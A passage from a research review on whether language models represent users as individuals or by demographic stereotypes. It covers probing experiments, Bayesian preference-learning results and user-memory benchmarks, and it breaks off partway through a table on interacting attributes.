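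In an individualized model, the last factor is P(y | g, e). Under stereotype lookup, the sum above is a weighted average of the group figures, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. If the model's only labels are the two ages in the example, the compiler question can raise its estimated chance of expertise to 20% at most, compared with 91% or 98% for an individualized model. A label such as "programmer" would raise this limit.

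The test is whether e still changes the prediction when the inferred g is held fixed. *Predictions with Uncertain Categorization* (Konovalova and Le Mens, 2016) reports a version of this test on people. Participants saw the levels of two hormones in rats and mice, then predicted the second hormone from the first in unlabeled blood samples. Rats averaged 80 on the first hormone and 60 on the second, while mice averaged 50 and 70. A sample with 80 or 90 on the first hormone almost certainly comes from a rat, so if only the species matters, the prediction is about 60 in both cases. But in one experiment the two hormones also rose together within each species, with a correlation of 0.7, so the prediction for the sample with 90 should be about 63.5. A model that used both the species and this correlation was the best fit for 63% to 72% of participants, depending on the condition, while the species-only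 model was the best fit for at most 4%. In the other experiment the hormones were uncorrelated within species, so the two models make the same predictions.

Konovalova and Le Mens point out that, with discrete features, a judge who uses categories optimally makes the same predictions as one who ignores them, so their experiments used continuous measurements.

The label can restrict the evidence even more if the judge commits to the most likely label. In Murphy, Chen and Ross's experiments in *Reasoning with uncertain categories*, most people predicted from the single most likely category, and only about 25% consistently weighed all the possible ones. A chatbot that used only the most likely category would treat a user who is 60% likely to be an older adult exactly like one who is 99% likely to be, and its answers would change abruptly as the estimate crossed 50%. But in the four experiments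 in *Noncategorical approaches to feature prediction with uncertain categories*, people most often predicted directly from which features occur together, without going through a category.

Holding g fixed is harder in a language model than in a blood sample. Even when the user's gender was stated, Gemma's internal reading of it drifted toward "female". Researchers can instead compare conversations with equal probe readings, or edit the activations. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the direction that a demographic cue adds to the activations. On Qwen3-8B, this worked up to 9.2 times as well as an instruction to ignore demographics. On Mistral-7B, the instruction sometimes backfired. Researchers need to check such edits in the conversation where they use them, because a direction's effect can change. In *Linear representations in language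 models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a direction that made a model answer as if questions were factual had the opposite effect after a long conversation about chakras.

Another option is mediation analysis, which splits the effect of e on the answer into a part that passes through g and a direct remainder. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) applied this method to a different internal variable, confidence, and found that shifts in it accounted for 67.1% of the effect of steering on how often a model declined to answer. If evidence works only through the label, the direct remainder should be zero. A remainder above zero is harder to interpret, because the probe may measure g poorly, or the model may use a finer label, such as "retired engineer", while the probe distinguishes only four age bands.

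The step from g to y also needs its own evidence. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that speech models often failed to adapt to a speaker's gender or age when asked to, including models that classified these attributes well.

### Predictions for five kinds of test

| Test | Pure lookup | Evidence works only through a label | Individualized model | Result that fits more than one |
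|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating on new facts | Estimate stays at the group figure | Estimate moves only when the inferred group does, and never past the most extreme group | Estimate moves with the strength of the evidence, even with the group fixed | Two groups still get different estimates after weak evidence |
| Combined attributes | One attribute decides, or separate effects add up | The same, for inferred attributes | One attribute can reverse the effect of another | A familiar combination gets its own description |
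| Agreement between models | Models share errors that lean toward the group average | The same, when they infer the same group | Models agree on how the person differs from the group | Models agree overall |
| Question-specific answers | Everyone in a group gets the same pattern of answers | Everyone with the same inferred label does | The pattern matches this person's own | High average accuracy |
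| False beliefs | The truth, or the group's usual mistake | The same, for the inferred group | This person's mistake, until they learn better | The model repeats the user's words |

Tests of updating are most useful when the facts point away from the group. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) had 12 models infer profiles of 150 invented users, and counted inferred traits that were based on a stereotype or on nothing at all. The rate was 44.8% for users who fit stereotypes and 37.0% for users who defied them, and every model had a higher rate for the users who fit. Facts that contradict a stereotype seem to reduce these unsupported guesses. But they also make the user less likely to be labeled as a member of the stereotyped group, so the result doesn't show that the models used the facts for anything other than choosing a label.

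Suppose older users generally need more help with software, but among bank programmers the older ones need less help with COBOL, a language from 1959. A model that adds a fixed effect for age to a fixed effect for occupation must get one of these wrong. A learned stereotype of the old COBOL programmer would get both right, so the test again needs rare combinations. Overlapping cues are a different problem. A pension, grandchildren and a hip operation are all signs of old age, and as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes, multiplying the likelihoods of such observations as if they were independent counts the evidence more than once. A model can make this mistake about an individual without any stereotype of the trait in question.

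*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in simulated respondents' attitudes. Lookup by political label would produce this pattern, but so would a model that always gave its best guess from a short description, because best guesses vary less within a group than real answers do.

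Agreement between models is weak evidence for either reading, because it may come from answers they would give about anybody. The seven models that Zhong and colleagues tested gave similar answers even with no information about the user, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.93 between pairs. A better test subtracts the group average from each model's estimate and from the person's true value. Only individualized modeling predicts that the remaining differences will agree across models and with the truth. Inconsistent answers across cues are also ambiguous. If a name and a dialect that signal the same group lead to different answers, the model isn't using the group label alone, but it may be using other associations of the name or the dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports such inconsistencies.

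Survey answers allow a similar subtraction. Stereotype lookup can predict that retired engineers tend to trust banks, and it may score well on average while missing the retired engineer who trusts banks on savings but not on mortgages. Predicting her answers requires information about her, and the score has to exclude what the average answer to each question already explains.

Stereotype lookup has the least information about individual false beliefs, like the traveler's about her flight. Suppose a user believes their website runs on a machine in Frankfurt, but a settings file they haven't read places it in Dublin. An individualized model predicts that the user will look for a fault in Frankfurt before reading the file and in Dublin afterward. A model could also answer "Frankfurt" because the user mentioned that city last, so the test has to name both cities equally often, vary their order,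 and otherwise change only whether the user has read the file.

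## Whether the encoded attribute follows what the user says

What users say about themselves is the simplest individuating information, and researchers can test whether a model's representation of the user follows it. The user states an attribute, such as being a man, and then discusses topics that people associate with a different group. After several turns, the researchers read the attribute from the model's activations. They compare this reading with one from conversations where the user makes the same statement but then discusses neutral topics, such as bread or watching movies. If the reading shifts away from the user's statement only with the stereotyped topics, the model is applying a stereotype that the user has already contradicted.

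### Setting a statement against a stereotype

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek and colleagues ran this test on the open chat models Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They collected 404 foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits linked to particular groups, mostly from 141 social science articles, and inserted them into sentence templates. A user with stereotypically Asian interests might say that miso soup is their favorite food and ask what else to try. Each conversation has an introduction and six such requests, all of which the model answers. The 14,000 conversations fall into four types, with 250 for each group or pair of groups.

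| User's introduction | Topics | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| States no identity | Neutral | 250 |
| States no identity | Stereotyped for one group | 3,000 |
| States an identity | Neutral | 3,250 |
| States an identity | Stereotyped for a different group | 7,500 |

The researchers took measurements after the introduction and after the first, third and sixth requests. They added the sentence "I think the race of this user is" (or the age, gender or socioeconomic status) and applied a linear probe whose options included "no information". They also computed the surprisal of each group name g as the next words:

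surprisal(g) = −log p(g | conversation and added sentence)

The model is most likely to name the group with the lowest surprisal. The other two measures used the model's answers, one to direct questions such as "What is my race?" and the other to indirect requests, such as for a story about the user at a festival from their culture. The researchers counted the answers that named only the group they were looking for.

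With neutral topics, the models mostly retained what users had told them. After six requests, Llama's probes still matched what the user had said in at least 91% of conversations for every attribute. OLMo's matched in 67% for age and 44% for gender. OLMo's probes matched less often over time even when nothing contradicted the user, so a change in its reading is not always due to a stereotype.

When users stated no identity, Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% of those with neutral topics. Llama's figure rose from 0% to 24.6%, and OLMo's stayed at 0%. But Gemma's answers to the indirect questions named an Asian identity only 0.2% of the time, while Llama's did so 25.8% of the time, up from about 2%. The count missed answers that implied a group without naming it, such as a story set at Lunar New Year, which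 may explain part of this difference. Even so, a large change in a probe's classifications is a poor guide to how much the answers will change.

The next table covers conversations in which the user's statement conflicted with the topics. For a selection of the 30 pairs, it gives the percentage of conversations in which the probe chose each group after six requests.

| User's statement | Topics stereotyped for | Gemma: stated group | Gemma: topics' group | Llama: stated group | Llama: topics' group |
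|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Women | 56% | 41% | 61% | 29% |
| Woman | Men | 69% | 29% | 55% | 39% |
| Non-binary | Men | 27% | 56% | 77% | 20% |
| White | Asian people | 32% | 68% | 43% | 54% |
| Black | Hispanic people | 24% | 74% | 99% | 1% |
| Asian | White people | 99% | 1% | 82% | 0% |
| Older adult | Teenagers | 90% | 7% | 100% | 0% |
| Low income | High income | 90% | 10% | 94% | 0% |

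In Gemma, the topics outweighed the user's statement for non-binary users, for White users whose topics were stereotyped for another race, and for anyone with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests who had stated another race. The topics overrode stated age and income much less often. Unlike in the case of the man who talked about clothing design, Gemma's probe still chose "male" for most men with stereotypically female interests, but it chose "female" for 41% of them, compared with 0.2% when the topics were neutral.

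The users' statements had some effect even where the topics usually outweighed them. Stereotypically Asian topics produced an "Asian" reading in 99% of conversations without a stated identity, but in only 62% to 68% when the user had said they were Hispanic, Black or White. Gemma's reading therefore reflects both the topics and the statements, but it gives the topics far too much weight when the user has just said who they are.

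Llama was more stable. In its one large failure in the table, the probe classified 54% of self-described White users with Asian interests as Asian. That figure overstates the failure, because the probe also misclassified about 25% of White users as Asian when the topics were neutral. In all of the conversations with Asian topics, "White" had the lowest surprisal, and Llama answered "White" every time the user asked directly. The probe's classification can therefore change while the model still has access to what the user said. Gemma did worse on the same direct question. It named the user's White identity in 12% of conversations with Asian topics and 48% of those with neutral ones, although it never named an Asian identity instead.

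### Whether the drift is a mistake

Some drift would be reasonable if users often misdescribed themselves. The topics carry information because the researchers included groups' actual preferences as well as stereotypes about them. As an invented example, suppose that 999 of every 1,000 users who introduce themselves as men are men, and that each of six topics is three times as common among women. Someone who treats the topics as independent would divide the odds of 999 to 1 by 3 six times, which gives 999 to 729, or a 58% chance that the user is a man.

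This calculation is wrong because the topics overlap. A person who designs clothes is also more likely to sew and follow fashion. What people say about their own gender or race is also usually enough to determine it, so an individualized model would keep "man" as the user's gender. The shift in Gemma's reading is therefore better evidence of stereotyping than of careful updating, at least for gender and race.

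### What the probe learned from

The clash experiment depends on how the researchers trained the probes. Chen and colleagues trained theirs on role-played conversations. A model told to play a 70-year-old tends to write about retirement, so the conversation's age label almost always matches the stereotyped topic. A probe that responds to talk of retirement scores as well as one that responds to the user's age. If a 25-year-old later asks about pensions and the probe classifies the user as an older adult, researchers cannot tell whether the language model made that association or the probe learned it from the role-play.

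Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes only on introductions, with 442 to 1,282 for each attribute. The introductions either stated an identity, as in "Hi, I'm a teenager", or gave no demographic information, and none mentioned foods or hobbies. When a conversation about miso soup shifts a probe's prediction toward Asian, the probe can't have learned that association from its training examples. The model's activations after the conversation must resemble those after a user says they are Asian, at least along the direction that the probe uses.

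However, a probe trained on short greetings may be unreliable in a long conversation. When users stated no identity and raised only neutral topics, such as liking bread, Gemma's age probe classified all of them as children after six requests, and Llama's did so for 90%. Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on openly stated traits transferred poorly to natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations transferred better, but they scored only between 0.52 and 0.72 on openly stated traits, where 1 is perfect, so they still miss a good deal of what users say outright.

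Steering gave mixed results. When Neplenbroek and colleagues pushed Gemma's activations toward "male" for men with stereotypically female interests, the share of conversations in which "male" had the lowest surprisal rose from 51% to 100%. Steering toward "no information" to prevent assumptions about users who hadn't stated an identity mostly failed. "Asian" still had the lowest surprisal in 96% of Gemma's conversations about stereotypically Asian topics, down from 98%. The share of Llama's answers to indirect questions that named a Hispanic identity rose from 34% to 42%. One possible reason is that the probe learned "no information" from greetings without a demographic statement, so its direction may indicate that the user hasn't stated an identity, not that the model hasn't assumed one.

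### Cues that move the reading

*Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) extended this approach to models with up to 24 billion parameters. The researchers trained probes on 2,500 messages in which users stated their gender, race and class and also mentioned someone different, as when a poor user mentioned a rich neighbor. This trained the probes to distinguish the user from other people in the text. The researchers then tested the probes on messages that revealed only a name, a job or an interest.

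The readings followed population statistics. Across 50 occupations, the gender reading rose with the actual share of women in the job, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 in the three larger models. The class reading also followed wages, but less closely, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.70. For OLMo 2 1B, whose training text is public, the researchers also measured the share of women among the people that text described as doing each job. This share correlated at 0.80 with the model's gender reading, so the associations probably come from the text.

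These results fit both stereotype lookup and an individualized model, because the job was the only clue to the user's gender. The two would give different results only when a second fact about the user conflicts with the first, as in the clash conversations.

Much smaller cues can also change the reading. One informal experiment changed one feature at a time, such as the spelling or a single word, in 48 neutral messages to Llama 3.2 3B. Adding an emoji switched the gender reading in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. More complex grammar raised the education reading, while switching between American and British spelling had almost no effect.

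The same experiment shows that a strong default can offset a clear statement by the user. The probability of "male" was 0.94 for a neutral message, 0.996 for one beginning "As a dad of three" and about 0.50 for one beginning "As a mum of three". In log-odds these are about 2.75, 5.5 and 0, so the two phrases shifted the probe's output by equal amounts in opposite directions. But "mum" should have been nearly decisive, and the probe still gave "male" even odds. The probes were trained on the same kind of role-played conversations as the Harvard group's, so the emoji effect could reflect how GPT-3.5 writes when it plays a woman, as well as what Llama associates with emojis. Retraining the probes on three other models gave very similar patterns, but this doesn't remove the problem if the training conversations contain the same stereotypes.

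*Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) studies models' impressions of users along two dimensions from social psychology, warmth and competence. Deas and McKeown asked three small models to write messages from users with particular traits, such as "friendly and meticulous", and trained probes to recover the traits from the activations. The best probes scored between 75 and 90 out of 100 and beat classifiers that only counted words. In real chats, models tended to hedge more when the probes gave a lower competence score.

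Although warmth and competence vary between individuals, these probes may not be closer to a model of the person than probes for age or race, because the models generated the training messages from their own associations with friendly or incompetent users. In one example, a "caring, unintelligent" user misspells several words in a request for help with a laptop. Deas and McKeown also compared versions of the same text in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, the variety that follows the norms of White Americans. The probes gave the African American Language versions lower scores for competence and, to a smaller extent, for warmth. Since the content was matched, the dialect itself lowered the scores, as stereotype lookup predicts. The study covered only opening messages, so it can't show whether a user's later messages would raise a low initial score.

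The cues in all these experiments are stronger or more isolated than those in ordinary chats. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, a later study of real conversations by Neplenbroek and colleagues, found that neither probes nor Kimi K2.6 identified users' demographics well, and that Kimi chose "male", "18–34 years old" and "native speaker" too often. So six stereotyped requests in a row can produce a confident demographic reading that real conversations seldom produce. The study also found that younger users talk about job searches more often, so a model that responds only to the topic can appear to respond to the user's age.

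### Replacing the user partway through

If a representation follows the individual user, it should change when a different person starts typing. The user-switching experiment on Llama 3.2 3B tested this with probes for four age groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 96 conversations in which a user from one age group sent two messages and a user from another group sent the next three. The new user announced the change in 48 of the conversations, and the change was abrupt in the other 48.

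When the new user announced the change, the reading moved to the new age group almost immediately. Without an announcement, it took up to two turns on average, depending on the new user's age. The reading changed fastest when the new user was an adolescent, with no delay in either condition.

The unannounced switches changed the topic along with the user. In one conversation, a child asks for a brontosaurus story, and the next message is a request for a memo about project deadlines. A probe that responded only to the topic would switch just as quickly. The announced switches can provide better evidence. In one, a mother takes over from her son and asks for dinosaur activities for a six-year-old, so the topic stays the same. The probe's reading still moved to "adult", which suggests that it can follow what a user says about who is speaking.

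The experimenters also asked the model for the user's age group. It answered "child" for most users, whatever their age, even though the probes were highly accurate on the same conversations. It did no better when it had to give a code word for the age group instead. Steering the activations toward the correct group improved both kinds of answer. Deas and McKeown found similar problems when users asked models for their impressions of the user. The models overwhelmingly replied that the user was warm and competent, so their accuracy was between 48% and 57%, close to chance. When they were asked about the author of a text instead, their accuracy was as high as 81% for warmth. A model's self-report is therefore weak evidence about what it represents, particularly when the user asks for it.

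The switching experiment is too small to provide strong evidence. It used one 3-billion-parameter model, a single layer and only four conversations for each ordered pair of age groups, and language models wrote all the conversations. The researcher had also trained the probes on role-played users, so stereotyped topics could have produced both the original readings and the updates.

### Larger and newer models

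The clash experiment covers only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are far weaker than current frontier models. A larger model might better retain what a user said. This is hard to test because outsiders can't read the activations of closed models and the questions can bias the answers. Choi and colleagues found that when a user asked Llama 3.1 models for a story about themselves, the main character was almost always female. They could not find neutral enough questions for the 70-billion-parameter version. Neplenbroek and colleagues used a similar story request as one of their gender questions, although their comparison with neutral topics should remove any constant bias.

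Newer models still respond to indirect cues. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's tests, GPT-5 refused over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", but when its stored memory mentioned the user's sport, its advice varied with the gender associated with that sport. According to Holmov and colleagues, *User Awareness in Frontier Models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models change their behavior based on the user's inferred identity but rarely mention doing so.

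A model can also detect that a user's label is wrong and still act on it. In an informal test, the operator's instructions told DeepSeek V4 Pro to be a friendly helper for young children, but the user wrote about investments and maternity leave. The model's written reasoning identified these as adult concerns, then planned to explain them in a child's terms. Only seven scenarios finished, and the model may have been following instructions. A researcher who saw only the answers would have concluded that the model had not detected that the user was an adult.

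### What fast updating can show

An individualized model should update quickly when a new person starts typing, but so should a model that relabels the user after each message. If recent topics largely determine the label, it will also change when the same user moves on to a new subject, which is the mistake Gemma made. Fast updating in one experiment and drift in the other could therefore come from the same process. The results for Gemma and Llama 3.2 3B are compatible with this explanation, though nobody has shown that one process produces both.

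Smooth changes in a representation are also not evidence that it encodes a user's tastes. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examined a model that recommends items from written profiles of its users. Edits to a profile moved the model's representation smoothly and in consistent directions. But when the researchers clustered 1,500 users by these representations, the clusters followed the wording of the profiles and matched the genres that users had actually reviewed no better than chance. A more targeted probe might have found information about taste that the clusters missed.

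So far, the switching results show only that the label changes quickly. To show more, an experiment would have to separate the speaker from the topic and then bring the first speaker back. Suppose a boy says that he is allergic to nuts, his mother takes over to ask about dinosaur activities, and the boy then returns to ask for a snack recipe. A language model could switch from "child" to "adult" and back using only a label. If it modeled each person individually, it would also apply the allergy to the boy's snack but not to a recipe his mother requests for herself, even if both wrote about the same food in the same style.

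## Whether the model learns a person's preferences and goals over a conversation

Preferences and goals differ widely within every demographic group. A user's age and gender don't reveal whether she would pay more to avoid a layover, so predicting her choices is a stronger test of whether a model knows her than inferring her age and gender. In the standard procedure, a user makes a series of choices, and researchers measure how much better a model predicts new choices as it sees more of them. They compare its improvement with that of an ideal Bayesian observer, which shows how much could be learned from the choices. A model that relies on what people typically want may predict well at first, but its predictions won't improve as it sees more choices.

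### Two rounds of an ideal update

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses 624 simulated users who choose flights. Flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Each user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature, and a negative weight means a preference for low values. The user multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and picks the flight with the highest total. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose. After each round, the researchers test the model on 100 new sets of flights without giving feedback. The users have no stated demographics.

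The ideal observer, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts by treating all 624 sets of weights as equally likely. After each choice, it applies Bayes' rule by ruling out every set that would have led to a different choice and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. It then averages the weights by their probabilities and recommends the flight that scores highest under that average.

Here is a smaller version with invented flights. Only duration and price matter, and there are four possible users, each with a probability of 25%. The last four columns show how each user would score each flight, with the user's weights for duration and price in brackets.

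| Round, flight | Duration | Price | Price only (0, −1) | Duration only (−1, 0) | Mostly price (−0.5, −1) | Mostly duration (−1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, A | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.90 | −0.30 | −1.05 | −0.75 |
| 1, B | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.50 | −0.55 | −0.65 |
| 1, C | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.10 | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.05 |
| 2, D | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.60 | −0.20 | −0.70 | −0.50 |
| 2, E | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.70 | −0.55 | −0.80 |
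| 2, F | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.70 | −0.80 | −1.10 | −1.15 |

At the start, the average weight is −0.625 for both features, so the Assistant recommends B. The user chooses B, which only the "mostly price" and "mostly duration" users would do. Their combined probability was 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so each now has a probability of 0.25 / 0.5 = 50%. The average weights become −0.75 and −0.75, which favor D (−0.60) over E (−0.675). But the user chooses E, so the "mostly price" user now has a probability of 100%, and the Assistant will predict every later choice correctly.

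An assistant that assumed everyone wants the cheapest flight would have recommended C and then E. It would also have been right in one of the two rounds, so only later rounds can show which assistant has learned about this user.

### How much the models learned

The table shows accuracy on the new flights for some of the assistants that Qiu and colleagues tested. Random guessing would score 33%. The human participants played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users.

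| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most untrained models gained little after the first round, although Llama 3 70B gained 13 points. Extending the task to 30 rounds or asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help Gemma. All of these models are much weaker than current ones, so their scores are weak evidence of how a frontier model would do.

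*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a milder version of the same problem in Llama 3.1 70B's internal beliefs about its opponent in repeated games. The beliefs changed by about as much as Bayes' rule requires in early rounds, but in later rounds they changed too little, though still in the right direction.

A model whose accuracy stays flat over a conversation may have learned something about the user but be unable to apply it. When Qiu and colleagues gave Gemma the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's preferences, still only 38% of its recommendations were correct. They also asked the models what the user preferred and calculated the best flight from the answers. This raised Gemma's accuracy to 48% and Gemini's to 57%.

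The results for real users look more like stereotype lookup. Qiu and colleagues had 500 people choose flights, and the untrained models predicted their choices well from the beginning but did not improve. Most people want cheap flights, so a model can do well by assuming that each user does too. This assumption is a stereotype of travelers in general rather than of a demographic group, and Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes it as a common default of untrained models. Untrained Gemma scored about 60% on simulated users whose preferences matched those the participants had stated, compared with 37% across all 624 simulated users. Its accuracy was also lower for users whose preferences were further from those it assumed before the first choice.

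### What training on a Bayesian model changed

Qiu and colleagues trained three small models on 6,240 simulated conversations. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user would choose. In the other, it made the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in early rounds. Training on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations worked better for all three models. After five rounds, Llama 3 8B reached 75% accuracy and Qwen 2.5 7B reached 68%, compared with 62% and 53% after training on correct answers. The mistakes alone don't explain the advantage, because Gemma reached only 45% when the researchers replaced 40% of the correct answers with random errors. A Bayesian mistake is a reasonable guess given the user's choices so far, so training on it can teach a model how much to conclude from those choices.

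The skill carried over to other tasks. In hotel recommendations, Gemma's final accuracy was 37% without training, 53% after training on correct answers and 66% after Bayesian training. In a web shopping task with real products, where a user might want an easily assembled bed with a wooden frame, the corresponding scores were 54%, 61% and 73%. Training directly on shopping data gave 84%. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, so the shopping result is better evidence that the models learned something general about inferring what a user wants. The trained models also improved over the rounds with real users. Their accuracy was lower than with simulated users, partly because people's choices matched their own stated preferences only about 60% of the time.

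*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes to test whether Qiu's models contain an estimate of the user's preferences. In the Bayesian-trained Gemma, the probes recovered beliefs about those preferences that were close to the ideal observer's. They recovered such beliefs less well from the version trained on correct answers, and not at all from the original model.

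The researchers then changed these beliefs by averaging activations from 500 conversations in which the user clearly had a certain preference, such as for low prices, and blending the average into the activations of other conversations. A model that uses its beliefs should change its recommendation only when the new preference favors a different flight. The Bayesian-trained model scored 77% on this test, while the model trained on correct answers scored 52%, close to chance. The model trained on correct answers therefore contained information about the user that it barely used.

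Reordering the first four rounds did not significantly change the Bayesian-trained model's accuracy, so it wasn't just following the user's latest choice. Although the "person" consists of four fixed numbers, the result is good evidence of individualized modeling, because there was no demographic group to look up and the recommendations depended on the user's own choices.

### Forgetting, failing to infer and failing to revise

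An assistant can forget a preference the user stated, fail to infer one the user only hinted at, or keep using one the user has since changed. All three lead to bad recommendations, so a single accuracy score can't show which errors the assistant made.

PrefEval, the benchmark from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), mainly tests whether a model retains a user's preference. Each of its 1,000 items pairs a preference with a later question, with up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation between them. In some versions the preference is meant to be implicit, but *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) points out that the users still state what they like fairly directly.

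*DynamicMem* (2026) tested systems that store notes about a user and retrieve them later. In one case, only a single email showed that the user liked in-depth technical white papers. One system, SimpleMem, answered correctly at the first three checkpoints, but after that it retrieved newer records about workshops and cooking instead of the email. A-Mem was best at remembering unchanged facts over the longest interval, while HippoRAG2 was best on questions about changed preferences, answering 68% correctly.

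*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examines models' failures to infer preferences. A simulated user might ask for help polishing an email that happens to mention what they eat, and later ask for a restaurant. The model must then pick which of four replies suits that user. OpenAI's models scored between 37% and 48%. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6% on histories of 32,000 tokens, while a model with only 4 billion parameters and a specially trained memory scored 62.9%. A small model with suitable training also beat much larger ones in the flight task.

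PersonaMem-v2 also gives users some preferences that fit the stereotype of their persona and some that contradict it. Accuracy was lower for preferences that contradict the stereotype, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to reliance on what is typical in the population. Stereotype lookup would produce this drop, but so would correctly combining a group average with weak hints about the user.

### When a preference changes

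In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate models' failure to revise what they have learned about a user. Each simulated user has six months of conversations, about 163,000 tokens on average. The user expresses a preference and later mentions a life event that changes it, without stating the new preference at that point. The model then chooses among five replies, one of which fits the outdated preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the right reply 52.8% of the time. The benchmark includes only questions that five models got wrong without seeing the conversations, so a model can score below the 20% expected from guessing.

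All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but only by 2.7 points on average. The outdated reply made up 29.2% of their errors, against the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Most of the excess came from conversations written by the model o3, where the figure was 38.2%. For conversations written by two other models, it was 25.7% and 24.6%. The averages are therefore weak evidence that models are especially prone to relying on old preferences.

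A smaller experiment with two newer models gives better evidence. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues kept only the conversations relevant to the preference, a median of 5,300 tokens. They then added one sentence in which the user stated the change.

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
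| Relevant conversations and a statement of the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Shortening the history didn't help, so forgetting is not the main problem. The models did better when told how the preference had changed, so they had often failed to infer the change from the event. GPT-6 Astra had chosen the outdated reply on 76 questions, and it got 33 of them right once it was told. Even then, it got about half of all 200 questions wrong, which suggests that it also has trouble recognizing which reply fits a preference.

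Searching the history for passages similar to the question reduced Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52% to between 40% and 42%, because a conversation about a new job may never mention the preference that the job changed. Stored notes can also do harm. In *TEPA* (2026), after users reversed their preferences, a system that only ever added to its memory succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 84% for a system without memory.

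But revising a preference after a life event may not require knowing the individual. In one HorizonBench example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct frameworks. A model could get this right from a stereotype of chief executives. On 87% of 60 questions, a majority of the human annotators who read the relevant messages chose the intended answer, but they may have used the same stereotype. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and found that only 17.5% of the participants' planned events were followed by large changes in several related preferences, so an assistant that kept the old preferences would have been mostly right after most events.

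### From remembering a preference to using it

If a user says she likes Italian food and the assistant repeats this a month later, it has shown only that it can retrieve a fact. Applying the fact to a choice she hasn't discussed is closer to modeling her. PersonaMem, the benchmark in *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), tests both with four-option questions. Fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 averaged 72% when they had to recall why a preference had changed, but about 36% when they had to apply the reason for a preference to a new kind of situation.

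In one of the new situations, a user likes her yoga class because it has a fixed weekly schedule. When she later mentions that she has no time to cook, the expected reply suggests weekly meal deliveries, since she seems to love routine. This takes more than recall, but a model could do it by labeling her a "routine lover" and looking up what such people like. A harder version would give her a more particular reason for liking the fixed schedule, such as a babysitter who only comes on Tuesdays. Her preference would then not be evidence that she likes routine, and a model that had kept track of her reason would suggest quick meals for the evenings when she has no babysitter.

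## Whether attributes combine or act one at a time

One fact about a user can change what another fact implies. For example, old age may suggest that a user needs help with software, but it can suggest the opposite if the user works in COBOL. Researchers can test whether a model accounts for this by describing people with every combination of two or more attributes (a factorial design) and checking whether the effect of one attribute depends on another.

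### A two-by-two test

Suppose these are the real shares of people who need basic terms explained in an answer about a COBOL error. The figures are invented, and log-odds are in brackets.

| | Aged 25 | Aged 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Not a programmer | 80% (1.39) | 90% (2.20) |
| Bank programmer | 50% (0.00) | 20% (−1.39) |

Age raises the log-odds by 0.81 for non-programmers and lowers them by 1.39 for programmers. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

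(−1.39 − 0.00) − (2.20 − 1.39) = −2.20

If the effects of age and occupation simply added up, the interaction would be zero and the older programmer's log-odds would be 0.00 + 0.81 = 0.81, a probability of 69%.

Whether attributes appear to interact also depends on the scale. In that additive case, age would add 10 percentage points for non-programmers but 19 for programmers, so a researcher who worked in percentages would report an interaction that doesn't exist in log-odds. A reversal like the one in the table is safer evidence of an interaction because it appears on any scale that keeps the values in the same order.

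An interaction between attributes is not enough to show that a model knows its user, because it may come from a learned stereotype of the subgroup, like people's ideas about Harvard-educated carpenters. The model's estimate also has to match real people.

| Model's estimate for the older bank programmer | Likely source | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
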